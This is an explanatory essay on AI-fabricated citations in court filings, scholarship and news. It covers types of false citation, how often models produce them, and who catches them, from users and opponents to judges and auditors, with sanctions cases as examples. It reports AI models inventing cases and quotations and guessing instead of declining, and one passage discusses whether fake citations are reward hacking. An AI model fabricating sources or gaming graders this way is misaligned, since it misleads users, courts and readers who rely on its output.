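# Who Catches AI Fabrications in Courts, Academic Publishing and Journalism

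## What an AI fabrication is and what it means to catch one

An AI fabrication is a source, quotation, person or event that an AI system made up and that someone then presents as real. Lawyers have relied on nonexistent judgments in court filings, researchers have cited nonexistent papers, and journalists have printed made-up quotations. The public knows about these incidents because somebody noticed the fabrication, and who noticed depends a good deal on what each reader could see and had a reason to check.

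Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent, and it returns *Harlow v. Denby Freight Co.*, 640 F.3d 1112, 1115 (7th Cir. 2011), with a sentence about what the court decided. No such case exists, but the citation has every part a real one has: the names of the parties, the volume, series of law reports and first page of the decision (640 F.3d 1112), the exact page the lawyer relies on (1115, called a pincite), the court and the year. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that each part needs its own check, and all the parts have to agree.

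The lawyer is the user, the professional or litigant who used the AI tool and put their name to the result. A self-represented (pro se) litigant can also be a user. Only the user is certain to know that *Harlow* came from a chatbot. A colleague who also signs the brief sees only the finished text. The opponent, meaning the other side in the lawsuit and its lawyers, then has to answer the argument, and anyone who hopes to argue that *Harlow* doesn't apply will want to read it. Then the judge, or the clerk who does the judge's research, has to decide whether the argument is right. If nobody has looked up the case by then, *Harlow* may end up in the court's decision, where later readers have good reason to believe it is real.

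A journal article or a news story passes from co-authors or colleagues to peer reviewers or editors, and then to readers. Judges, peer reviewers, editors and the moderators of preprint sites (where researchers post papers before peer review) are gatekeepers, because their job includes deciding whether to accept the work. Outsiders, such as readers, librarians, rival reporters and independent auditors, have no formal role in producing or accepting it. A falsely named person, someone credited with words or a publication that are not theirs, is unusual in being able to tell that something is wrong as soon as they come across it, without checking a database.

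### Five types of false citation

Writers on AI often use "hallucination" for every kind of false output, but two kinds need to be distinguished here. *Harlow* is a fabrication because the case does not exist. In a misrepresentation, the source exists but does not support the claim, as when a lawyer cites a real case for a rule it does not contain.

Liu and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, drew a finer list from US court filings, with five types:

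- A non-existent case. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a self-represented plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision.
- A mismatched name. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited a case called *Tinch* under a number in Westlaw, a subscription legal database, that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
- A wrong page. The case is the right one, but the cited page does not support the point. The nearest court example is *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, where the lawyer had given no page at all and the court warned that it would disregard such citations.
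- A misquotation. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* quoted a sentence from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, that is not in it.
- A misstated holding, the holding being the point of law that a case decided. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, the defendant's lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must show. The decision has nothing on the subject.

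The types on this list call for different checks. In their plain-language account, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note that a database lookup can expose a non-existent case or a mismatched name, but catching the other three types requires the opinion itself. Scholarship and news have close equivalents of these types.

| Type in law | What a legal checker needs | Equivalent in scholarship | Equivalent in news |
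|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A database lookup | A paper nobody wrote | An invented person, report or event |
| Mismatched name | A database lookup | A real title under another paper's authors | A real remark credited to the wrong person |
| Wrong page | The full text with official page numbers | The wrong page of a real paper | A real quotation placed in the wrong speech or interview |
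| Misquotation | The full text | Words that are not in the paper | Words the speaker never said |
| Misstated holding | The full text and someone able to judge it | A finding the paper does not report | A real study or statement with its meaning changed |

A checker looks up a scholarly reference field by field. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026), for instance, splits a reference into title, authors, venue and year, then scores each against the closest real papers in a large academic index. No index covers everything people have said, so checking a quotation in a news story takes a recording, a transcript or a call to the person quoted. A statute is among the easiest sources to check, because anyone with the text can see how many articles it has. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi data protection law and its European counterpart, the GDPR, counts three kinds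 of error separately: article numbers beyond the end of the law, existing articles that are the wrong ones, and a repealed article that a model treats as still in force.

What counts as a fabrication is partly a matter of convention. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) treats a real paper cited with the wrong year or journal as a slip and counts it as real. A real title with a different paper's authors counts as fabricated, because the combination identifies a work that does not exist. By the same rule, a mismatched case name is a fabrication, and so is a misquotation if the model composed the words, even if the case is real. A misstated holding is a misrepresentation, and a wrong page number may be just a typo. People made typos before chatbots too, and Liu and colleagues came across more than ten in the citations of federal appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021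 that the human authors had missed.

### What counts as catching

Catching a fabrication takes two steps, noticing and confirming. Reporting it and correcting it come afterwards, and either can fail to happen.

If the opponent's lawyer searches for *Harlow* in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and finds nothing, the lawyer has noticed a possible fabrication but hasn't confirmed it. When Liu and colleagues ran 27,949 distinct citations from those older appellate briefs through CourtListener, 2,854, about a tenth, returned no match. Most of the missing ones carried numbers from Westlaw or Lexis, the two big commercial services. Someone who took every empty search as proof of fabrication would accuse a lot of honest lawyers. To confirm a fabrication, the lawyer would have to search a fuller database, open volume 640 at page 1112, or ask the other side for a copy of the decision.

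Two measures describe how well a checker catches fabrications. Recall is the share of fabrications it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. A checker that treats every empty search as proof of fabrication has high recall on non-existent cases but poor precision. Both measures apply to people and to automatic checkers, which Liu and colleagues tested on all five types.

Once the opponent is sure that a brief contains a fabrication, they can tell the court, call the other lawyer and let them withdraw the brief quietly, or win on other grounds and say nothing. Only the first option is likely to leave a public trace. A recorded case, meaning an incident that became public because someone caught and reported it, therefore requires someone willing to speak as well as someone who noticed. Auditors, by contrast, check a whole body of work, or a defined sample of it, whether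 or not anyone has complained, so they can find fabrications that everyone else missed or kept to themselves.

The earlier a fabrication is caught, the less harm it does. A user who catches *Harlow* before filing the brief deletes it and loses a few minutes, and usually nobody else hears of it. After filing, the checking falls to other people, and Liu and colleagues cite several US court decisions for the view that opposing counsel, clerks and judges are badly placed to do it. Later still, a judge may have relied on *Harlow* in a ruling, or a researcher may have built on a fabricated finding. Withdrawing the original brief or paper does not undo that, so whoever corrects the error also has to trace what relied on it.

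### Why language models still fabricate

A language model writes by producing likely continuations of the text so far. Citations have a regular format that is easy to reproduce, but the details of a particular case, such as that it begins on page 1112 of volume 640, may appear rarely or never in the training data. When those details are missing, the model can still produce a citation in the right format.

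A language model could also decline to answer, but often doesn't, partly because of how it is scored. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that training and evaluation reward guessing, an analysis that *Commit or Abstain?* (Naboulsi and Demir, 2026) takes up. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. The same 10% guess then loses 0.8 points on average.

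Demir tested how models behave when there is no right answer to find. The test used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case whose holding was hidden, and asked models to pick that holding from a list that included "none of these". In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the true holding in the list with a similar one from another case. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered passages. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the figures may not apply to the best systems. But the situation is common in practice, such as when a lawyer asks for a case to support a weak argument and none exists.

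Asking a model for sources can make it fabricate more. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve open models, some trained only on bulk text and others also post-trained, meaning that developers had shaped them into assistants. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of post-trained models' answers with a false citation rose from 34% to 74%. Length doesn't explain the rise, because a prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources produced a rate 28 points lower. Naboulsi suspected that training had rewarded models for adding citations, since a grader who counts sources without opening them would prefer answers with more of them. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated on obscure sources, and it wasn't. Models that were simply following the instruction to cite could also produce the same numbers. Naboulsi's verdict on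 the training explanation is "possibly, but not proven", and the study included none of the leading commercial models.

### How often they do it

Liu and colleagues have the longest series of measurements of false US case citations. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 case citations against CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to a low of 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, but had risen to 6.57% by GPT-5.1. The count covers only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so misquotations and misstated holdings would add to these rates.

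Those figures are out of date, since OpenAI has moved on to GPT-6.2, but they show that even a low rate of false citations leaves a lot of checking to do. If each citation has a 1.23% chance of being false, independently of the others, a brief with twenty citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false one. At 6.57%, the chance is 74%. The newer models in the series also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

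The most quoted figures for the models of late 2026 come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, but they measure something else. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its AA-Omniscience test with 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law. The main score penalises wrong answers, the firm arguing that unpenalised guesses encourage models to attempt every question. The test also produces a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the rate is the share it answered wrongly when it could have declined.

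Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, so Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers, or of its citations, are false. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42 in every 100 and comes to about five wrong answers. For Claude Opus 5.5, the published scores imply roughly 17 per 100 questions. The figures do show that some of the most capable models available still guess about half the time when they lack the answer.

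Newer tests of citations themselves are more encouraging about outright invention. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) put questions on Thai law to 33 models. Working from memory, the best models almost never cited a section that doesn't exist, while GLM 5.3 Flash, a smaller model, invented 14.9% of its citations. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero. The high rates, up to 23.8%, came from models that rarely or never used the tool. Invention is also rare in scholarly citations when a model has real records to choose from, which is easier than recalling papers unaided. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the records it had received, and GPT-5 had no such citations.

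Misrepresentation has not followed the same trend. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined eight systems that retrieve legal texts and then write answers using GPT-5 or older models. They found at least one unsupported claim in 8% to 48% of answers, depending on the system and the body of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, which produced 5,140 citations to numbered legal provisions. Only 1.6% of the provisions did not exist, but another 45.2% were real provisions that did not support the claim. The best model, GPT-5.4, had 90.3% of its citations right and the worst had 23.1%. A checker who confirmed only that each provision existed would have passed more than 98% of the citations, even though nearly half of those were wrong.

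## What recorded cases can and cannot show

Tests of AI models measure how often they produce false citations, but researchers have to look at recorded cases to find out who notices them. For courts, the most widely cited collection is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started it in 2025 after realising how little data there was on the problem.

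### What gets into the database

Each entry in Charlotin's database is a court decision, not a filing or a citation. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that a party had relied on false AI output. An accusation from the other side isn't normally enough, but Charlotin makes some exceptions for unconfirmed AI use and describes them as judgment calls. The database is not meant to cover every fake citation.

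The database covers misrepresentations as well as fabrications. Demir counted 2,203 entries on 19 October 2026, of which 933 involved a misrepresentation. Many entries contain both kinds of error. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the database lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones.

The database held 1,455 decisions in mid-May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. By late November, Robert put the total at 2,334. The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded the October version. It counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. About twenty involved neither, such as those about expert witnesses or judges. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in a little over nine months of 2026.

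More recently the numbers seem to have fallen. Robert gives 462 cases worldwide for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, but some of it may come from the delay in finding decisions. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reports that the database held 719 incidents in mid-December 2025. Ten months later, by Demir's figures, it held 939 from before 2026. At the pace of early 2026, about 80 of the extra 220 would date from the last two weeks of December, so most of the rest are probably earlier decisions that Charlotin found late. The third-quarter figure would have to grow by 23% to match the first quarter's.

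Some courts are also much easier to search than others. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found about 720 federal and 340 state cases in Charlotin's data, yet litigants bring the vast majority of all US cases in state courts (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Federal dockets and filings are all in one system, PACER, while state records are scattered. The two-to-one split is therefore very weak evidence that fabrications are more common in federal courts.

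Being on a list of suspected cases also does not prove that AI made anything up. Filevine, a legal software company, narrowed a database of 1,314 suspected cases to 103 federal matters involving lawyers. Its paper *solving hallucinations with lois* reports that the ruling in nine of those matters found no AI hallucination, usually because the error was a misquotation or an accidental misattribution. Other court orders described the problem without listing every false citation, so the number of decisions does not reliably indicate the number of fabrications.

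### Who did the catching

Charlotin's table has columns for the court, the date, the party who used AI, the tool, the type of false content, the outcome and any monetary penalty, but none for who caught the fabrication. A "Source" line under some entries names a person, but that person appears to be whoever told Charlotin about the decision.

Finding out who noticed a fabrication therefore requires reading the court's order, and orders vary in how much they explain. In *LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal, the plaintiff's lawyer found six non-existent cases in the opening brief, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the court itself found the errors. The database's summary of *Mata* mentions challenges from both opposing counsel and the court but doesn't make clear who noticed first.

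In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any fabrications. After the court had ruled, Charlotin, who was outside the case, ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker he had developed, and found at least two.

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn read the orders behind 114 US entries involving lawyers, dated June 2023 to 7 October 2025. The paper examines which lawyers file fabrications, so it does not separate cases that opponents caught from cases that courts caught. The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices and another 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers, which gives the often-repeated figure of 90% for solo and small firms.

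That 90% does not measure the risk of using AI at a small firm, because it counts only fabrications that got past a firm's own checks and that somebody else then caught. Small and solo practices also dominate the US legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would make up a large share of any list of lawyers' mistakes. Large firms may fabricate less, or they may have more colleagues checking citations before a brief goes out, and the count cannot separate the two explanations. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%, which could mean that plaintiffs' lawyers file more fabrications or that defence lawyers are better at catching them.

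Counts from other countries use different rules. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched public decisions for phrases that judges use when they cannot verify an authority. Between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. In 54 of the decisions, the court never identified the citations, so the true number is probably higher. In 29, the court did not establish whether AI was the source. Macintosh Zheng, who is building a citation checker, calls the count a minimum because the search cannot find fabrications that everyone missed.

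The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in October 2026. It includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones.

Self-represented litigants are the largest group in all three countries, at 59% of Charlotin's US entries, 64% of Lee's UK entries and 78% of the Canadian decisions. They often don't know that AI can invent cases, and Liu and colleagues add that they lack access to commercial legal databases. They plausibly file more fabrications per brief than lawyers do, but these percentages can't show that, because they also depend on how many self-represented litigants use AI and how closely anyone checks their filings. Lee warns against using the UK figures to compare error rates between groups.

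### Why users get no credit

The biggest bias in these counts is that they leave out fabrications that users catch themselves. To take invented numbers, suppose AI tools give lawyers and litigants 1,000 fabrications, and users remove 800 before filing. Opponents catch 90 of the remaining 200, judges catch another 40, and 70 go unnoticed. Suppose also that every catch by an opponent or judge leads to a published decision.

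| Who caught it (invented numbers) | Fabrications | Share of all 1,000 | Recorded cases | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| Opponents | 90 | 9% | 90 | 69% |
| Judges | 40 | 4% | 40 | 31% |
| Nobody | 70 | 7% | 0 | 0% |

Recorded cases cannot show how often users catch fabrications, however many cases are added, because the fabrications users catch never reach the courts. Users stopped four out of every five fabrications, but none of those catches appears in the 130 recorded cases. The record would be the same if users had caught 8,000 of 8,200 fabrications or none of 200, since 200 would reach the courts either way.

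In a few recorded cases, users noticed the fabrications too late. In *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado disciplinary case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer found the problem before a hearing and did not alert the court.

Recorded cases can show who catches the fabrications that users miss, provided someone reads the orders. But comparing shares of the recorded catches can exaggerate differences in skill, because opponents read the briefs before judges do. In the example, opponents caught 90 of 200 fabrications, or 45%, and judges caught 40 of the remaining 110, or 36%. Those rates are much closer than the shares of recorded catches, which were 69% for opponents and 31% for judges.

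The shares also depend on who reports their catches. If opponents in the example had settled half of their 90 catches privately with the other lawyer, the record would contain 45 catches by opponents and 40 by judges, and the two would look about equally important. Some catches by judges also go unrecorded. Pfefferkorn left out a case in which a lawyer faced questions about hallucinations at oral argument, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.

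Dividing recorded cases by the total number of filings understates how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, another legal software company, compares the recorded US cases with roughly 200 million filings and gets a tiny rate. Clio acknowledges that the recorded cases leave out every fabrication nobody caught, and that the total includes filings written without AI. The tracker of newsroom incidents also lacks a usable denominator, but audits of published papers have one because the auditors know how many papers they checked.

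### Estimating what nobody caught

There is a standard way to estimate how many errors two checkers have both missed. It works if they searched the same material independently. Suppose that the filed briefs contain *N* fabrications. The first checker finds *n*₁ of them, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists. If the searches were independent, the first checker should have found the same share of the second checker's list as of the whole:

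*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, and therefore *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The less the cases found by different checkers overlap, the more cases probably remain unfound.

In the invented example, 200 fabrications reached the courts, and opponents find 90 of them. If judges check every brief without seeing what the opponents wrote, and find 80, of which 36 are also on the opponents' list, the formula gives 90 × 80 / 36 = 200, the correct total. Together the two groups found 134 different fabrications, so 66 of the estimated 200 are still hidden.

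But judges read the opponent's response, and they often look up a citation because the opponent has complained about it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing counsel often point out the fake cases and that judges sometimes discover them. If judges confirm all 90 of the opponents' catches and find 40 more themselves, *n*₂ is 130 and *m* is 90, and the formula gives 90 × 130 / 90 = 130. This estimate equals the number of fabrications already known and omits the 70 that everyone missed.

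Sometimes a court's discovery alerts the opponent. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the opposing lawyers learned of the fabricated citations only after the court had ordered an explanation. Counting those lawyers as a second, independent catcher would inflate the overlap in the same way. Some courts want their own checks and the opponent's to be linked. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court told the parties that it expected them to alert it to such errors.

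Assigning each case only to the person who noticed first fails for a different reason. The two lists then have no cases in common, so *m* is zero and the formula has no answer. An order may state that the opponent spotted the fabrication, but it can't show whether the judge would have spotted it unaided, which the calculation requires.

The estimate would probably be too low even if judges and opponents checked citations without seeing each other's work, because some false citations are harder for everyone to catch. For example, if each checker finds 80% of 100 non-existent cases and 10% of 100 subtly altered quotations, each catches 90, and the expected overlap is 64 + 1 = 65. Both checkers find mostly the non-existent cases, so their lists overlap more than they would if all the citations were equally hard to catch. The formula therefore gives about 125, when the true total is 200.

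Comparing two databases instead of two catchers also has problems. Liu and colleagues list more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, but they merged their own finds with Charlotin's, so the two lists are not independent. Even with independent lists of court decisions, researchers could estimate only how many such decisions exist, including those on neither list. The estimate would still leave out fabrications that no court mentioned, including the 800 in the example that users deleted from their drafts.

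## Users and the colleagues who sign with them

The user has the first chance to catch a fabrication but may not feel much need to look for one. The chatbot produced *Harlow* when the lawyer asked for a case that supports the argument, so it contains what the lawyer hoped to find. Looking it up also takes some of the time that the chatbot was supposed to save.

### How much people check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute conducted in May 2025. They surveyed 1,503 people, a sample chosen to resemble the US population. One open-ended question asked whether, why and how people checked the results they got from generative AI. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% described checking rarely or never. Only 13%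 of people said they always checked.

A quarter of the answers mentioned comparing the output with another source, which would normally expose *Harlow*. Others may do this without mentioning it. But 11% of people said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit could let through errors that are hard to spot, and a perfectly formatted fabricated citation is such an error.

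People who didn't check often said the task was unimportant, that they trusted the tool, or that checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time. Some checked at first but stopped after the results kept turning out right. That's a natural response, but it works badly when errors are rare. Liu and colleagues measured a false-citation rate of 1.23% for GPT-4o. At that rate, a lawyer could check 50 citations and still have a 54% chance of finding no false ones.

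These are self-reports from the general public, and people may claim to check more than they do. Professionals have more at stake, but they are short of time. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically about AI output.

In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) watched five journalism students use a tool built on GPT-4 for 14 weeks to turn news articles into scripts for short videos. The students typically edited about half of each script, but they still often accepted overly positive language and meaningless phrases. So did two professional television journalists in a separate four-week study. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the participants were experts in journalism but new to this kind of video, and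 treated the tool as the expert.

The explanation would also apply to a lawyer working in an unfamiliar field, although the bad lines were not fabricated sources and seven people is a tiny sample. The students had an editor who reviewed every video, asked for changes and could refuse to publish. Wang and colleagues found that this criticism was essential for spotting errors.

In the best-known experiment on over-trust in AI advice, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to ChatGPT in 2023. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, people using it on difficult tasks were about 20% less likely to make the correct recommendation, and many had followed a convincing but wrong analysis. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, so the size of the effect has probably changed. But users are still likely to miss an error if it comes with a convincing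 argument.

### The reasons lawyers give

A judge who suspects that a brief contains fabrications usually issues an order to "show cause", which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. The lawyers' answers are the best available evidence of why they didn't check, but the lawyers were trying to reduce a penalty, and judges have disbelieved several of them.

Many lawyers blame a lack of time. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, drafted a motion with Claude because of "tight time constraints". The motion contained fabricated quotations. *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic, Inc* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025) records that Cassie Preston, a lawyer at the large firm Gordon Rees, explained that she had taken on a bankruptcy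 case for a family friend. She had little experience of such cases and no time to make up for it. She told the judge that she normally checked citations in Westlaw but had not done so for this motion.

Other lawyers trusted a product designed for legal work. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, describes one such lawyer on each side of the case. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, used legal research software whose designer her firm had met through a training course. She first said the software covered the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. When Judge Sharion Aycock asked why she had used it for a Mississippi case, Williams changed her account and said it covered the whole region. Her opponent, Kathleen Wilson, drafted a brief with First Drafts, a program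 for writing legal documents.

Wilson also said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly made the same claim, and that some had mistaken the chatbot for a legal database like Westlaw. By 2026 the excuse was weaker. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of the public already thought that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Mississippi's federal courts, rejected ignorance as an excuse.

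Some lawyers relied on a colleague. Varona (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* that the two immigration lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* did not vet the citations of the unlicensed writers who drafted their briefs. In *Withers*, two lawyers signed briefs that someone else had drafted.

### Whether a second signature helps

Wilson and Williams came from other states, so the court's rules required each of them to work with a Mississippi lawyer who would share responsibility for the case. Shauncey Ridgeway signed with Wilson, and Mark McClinton signed with Williams. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a brief certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, so two lawyers had certified every brief.

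In late 2025 the court could not find six of the cases cited in three of these briefs, four in the city's briefs and two in Withers's. The lawyers on both sides learned about the fabrications from the court's order of 10 December, so neither side can have complained about the other's fake cases before then.

Neither co-signer had checked the citations. Ridgeway had discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson but had not looked up the cases. McClinton did not know that the city's motions were being filed. He had let Williams add his signature to earlier documents without reading them, and he did not open the motions when the court's system notified him. Neither co-signer used AI or knew that their colleague did.

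A co-signer can catch errors by checking the citations, as Ridgeway did after the order arrived. She checked everything Wilson had filed since the case reached that court and found misrepresentations of the law in several other filings, including a fake quotation, and one of the nonexistent cases in another brief. She had missed these errors when she was only lending her signature.

Suppose, for illustration, that a drafter misses 20% of fabrications, and that a co-signer who checks every citation would also miss 20%. If their misses are independent, only 4% of fabrications get past both. But if the co-signer checks only one brief in ten, 18.4% get through, compared with 20% if there were no co-signer. If the drafter also takes less care because a colleague will be signing, and misses 25%, then 23% get through, which is worse than having no co-signer. Nothing in the *Withers* order suggests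 that Wilson or Williams took less care for that reason, but McClinton's arrangement would have given Williams false reassurance if she had counted on him.

Courts can give co-signers a reason to read what they sign by punishing them. Aycock fined Ridgeway and McClinton $1,000 each, removed them from the case and referred them for professional discipline. The drafters, Wilson and Williams, received larger fines of $2,500 and $3,500 and a two-year ban from appearing in that court. Judges do not always punish the other lawyers in a case. When lawyers from the firm Butler Snow filed citations that ChatGPT had invented, the judge sanctioned three of them but spared two others who had not helped to draft the briefs, according to Ropes & Gray, another law firm.

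### Firms that had policies

Williams, a partner, ignored her own firm's policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output. In its response to the court in the Jackson Hospital case, Gordon Rees (2025) stated that it too had adopted an AI policy, in June 2023, and that Preston would have avoided the problem by following it. That is true, but the policy left verifying AI output to "the user", so the only lawyer required to check the output was the one most likely to trust it. The firm also had no specific record that Preston had acknowledged the policy.

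Other people caught Preston's errors. She represented a company that wanted the bankrupt hospital to pay it out of Medicare money. At two hearings in July 2025, the judge pointed out that regulations she had cited did not support her argument. She then asked the court to reconsider its ruling against her client. The judge was sceptical by then and checked the motion's citations independently. On 21 August the hospital and one of its lenders each filed a list of citations that were nonexistent, misquoted or misdescribed. Her firm's management first heard about the problem a week later, when the court ordered the firm to explain itself.

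A partner at Gordon Rees went through about 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared, picked out the court filings with legal citations and checked them. The partner found one more filing with an AI fabrication, in a Georgia case where somebody had already alerted the court. In September the firm adopted a policy requiring lawyers to check every citation in a pleading or confirm that another lawyer on the case has done so.

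The trouble continued. In December 2025 a federal magistrate judge in another case, *Villalovos-Gutierrez v. Pol*, warned Gordon Rees's side that several citations did not support the points beside them, and that it must not file AI-invented ones. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the opponent in *Huynh v. Redis Labs* also accused the firm of invented quotations and reversed holdings, and said the same partner had handled both cases. The *Huynh* claim is so far only an accusation, and lawyers stretched precedents long before AI. The December warning is better evidence, but it came only a few weeks after the partners' training, and the brief that prompted it may predate the new policy.

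Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in New York, had more safeguards. It required its lawyers to take two training modules and told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". In April 2026 it apologised to a judge for false citations in an emergency motion in a cross-border bankruptcy. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) quotes the firm's letter, which said that nobody had followed its AI policy and that a separate review of the citations had missed the errors. The firm made roughly 40 corrections across several documents, some of them to ordinary human mistakes.

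Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that opposing counsel, Boies Schiller Flexner, brought the errors to Sullivan & Cromwell's attention. Law360 also reports that earlier in 2026, in a lawsuit against Amazon, Boies Schiller's own lawyers failed to catch AI errors that a lawyer from another firm had put into a joint filing. Different lawyers may have worked on the two cases, so the comparison proves little by itself. But it is what one would expect if lawyers look harder for mistakes in an opponent's brief than in a partner's, which they read for reassurance.

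A policy can protect a firm even if it does not prevent the error. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that the judge cited Butler Snow's repeated warnings and controls as a reason to punish the individual lawyers more heavily. The same precautions helped to clear the firm. Gordon Rees also escaped further sanctions after paying its opponents' fees and agreeing to more training. It is not known how many fabrications such policies prevent.

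### What users do once they know

A user who learns of one fabrication is well placed to find any others, because they know which other documents the tool helped write. Ridgeway searched for more, and so did Sullivan & Cromwell, which reviewed all its filings in the case again. Many of the lawyers in the sanctions orders defended their briefs instead.

Preston filed two more documents with further errors less than ninety minutes before her hearing, five days after her opponents had listed the bad citations. One of the fabricated quotations appeared again, now credited to a different case. She dismissed the suggestion of AI use as speculation, and when the judge asked whether anyone had used generative AI on the motion, she said no. Two months later she admitted that this was untrue.

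In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit sent the lawyer Heather Hersh a list of 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in her reply brief. Most of the quotations were attributed to real cases, so she would not have caught them by checking only that the cases existed. One attributed invented words to the opponent's brief. The court accepted that Hersh had not noticed any of this in the three months since filing, but rejected her explanation that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges looked through the summaries on the free legal sites she named and found none of the false quotations. Hersh then admitted using AI but said it was only to organise her arguments, which the court did not believe either. It fined her $2,500 and indicated that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been open from the start.

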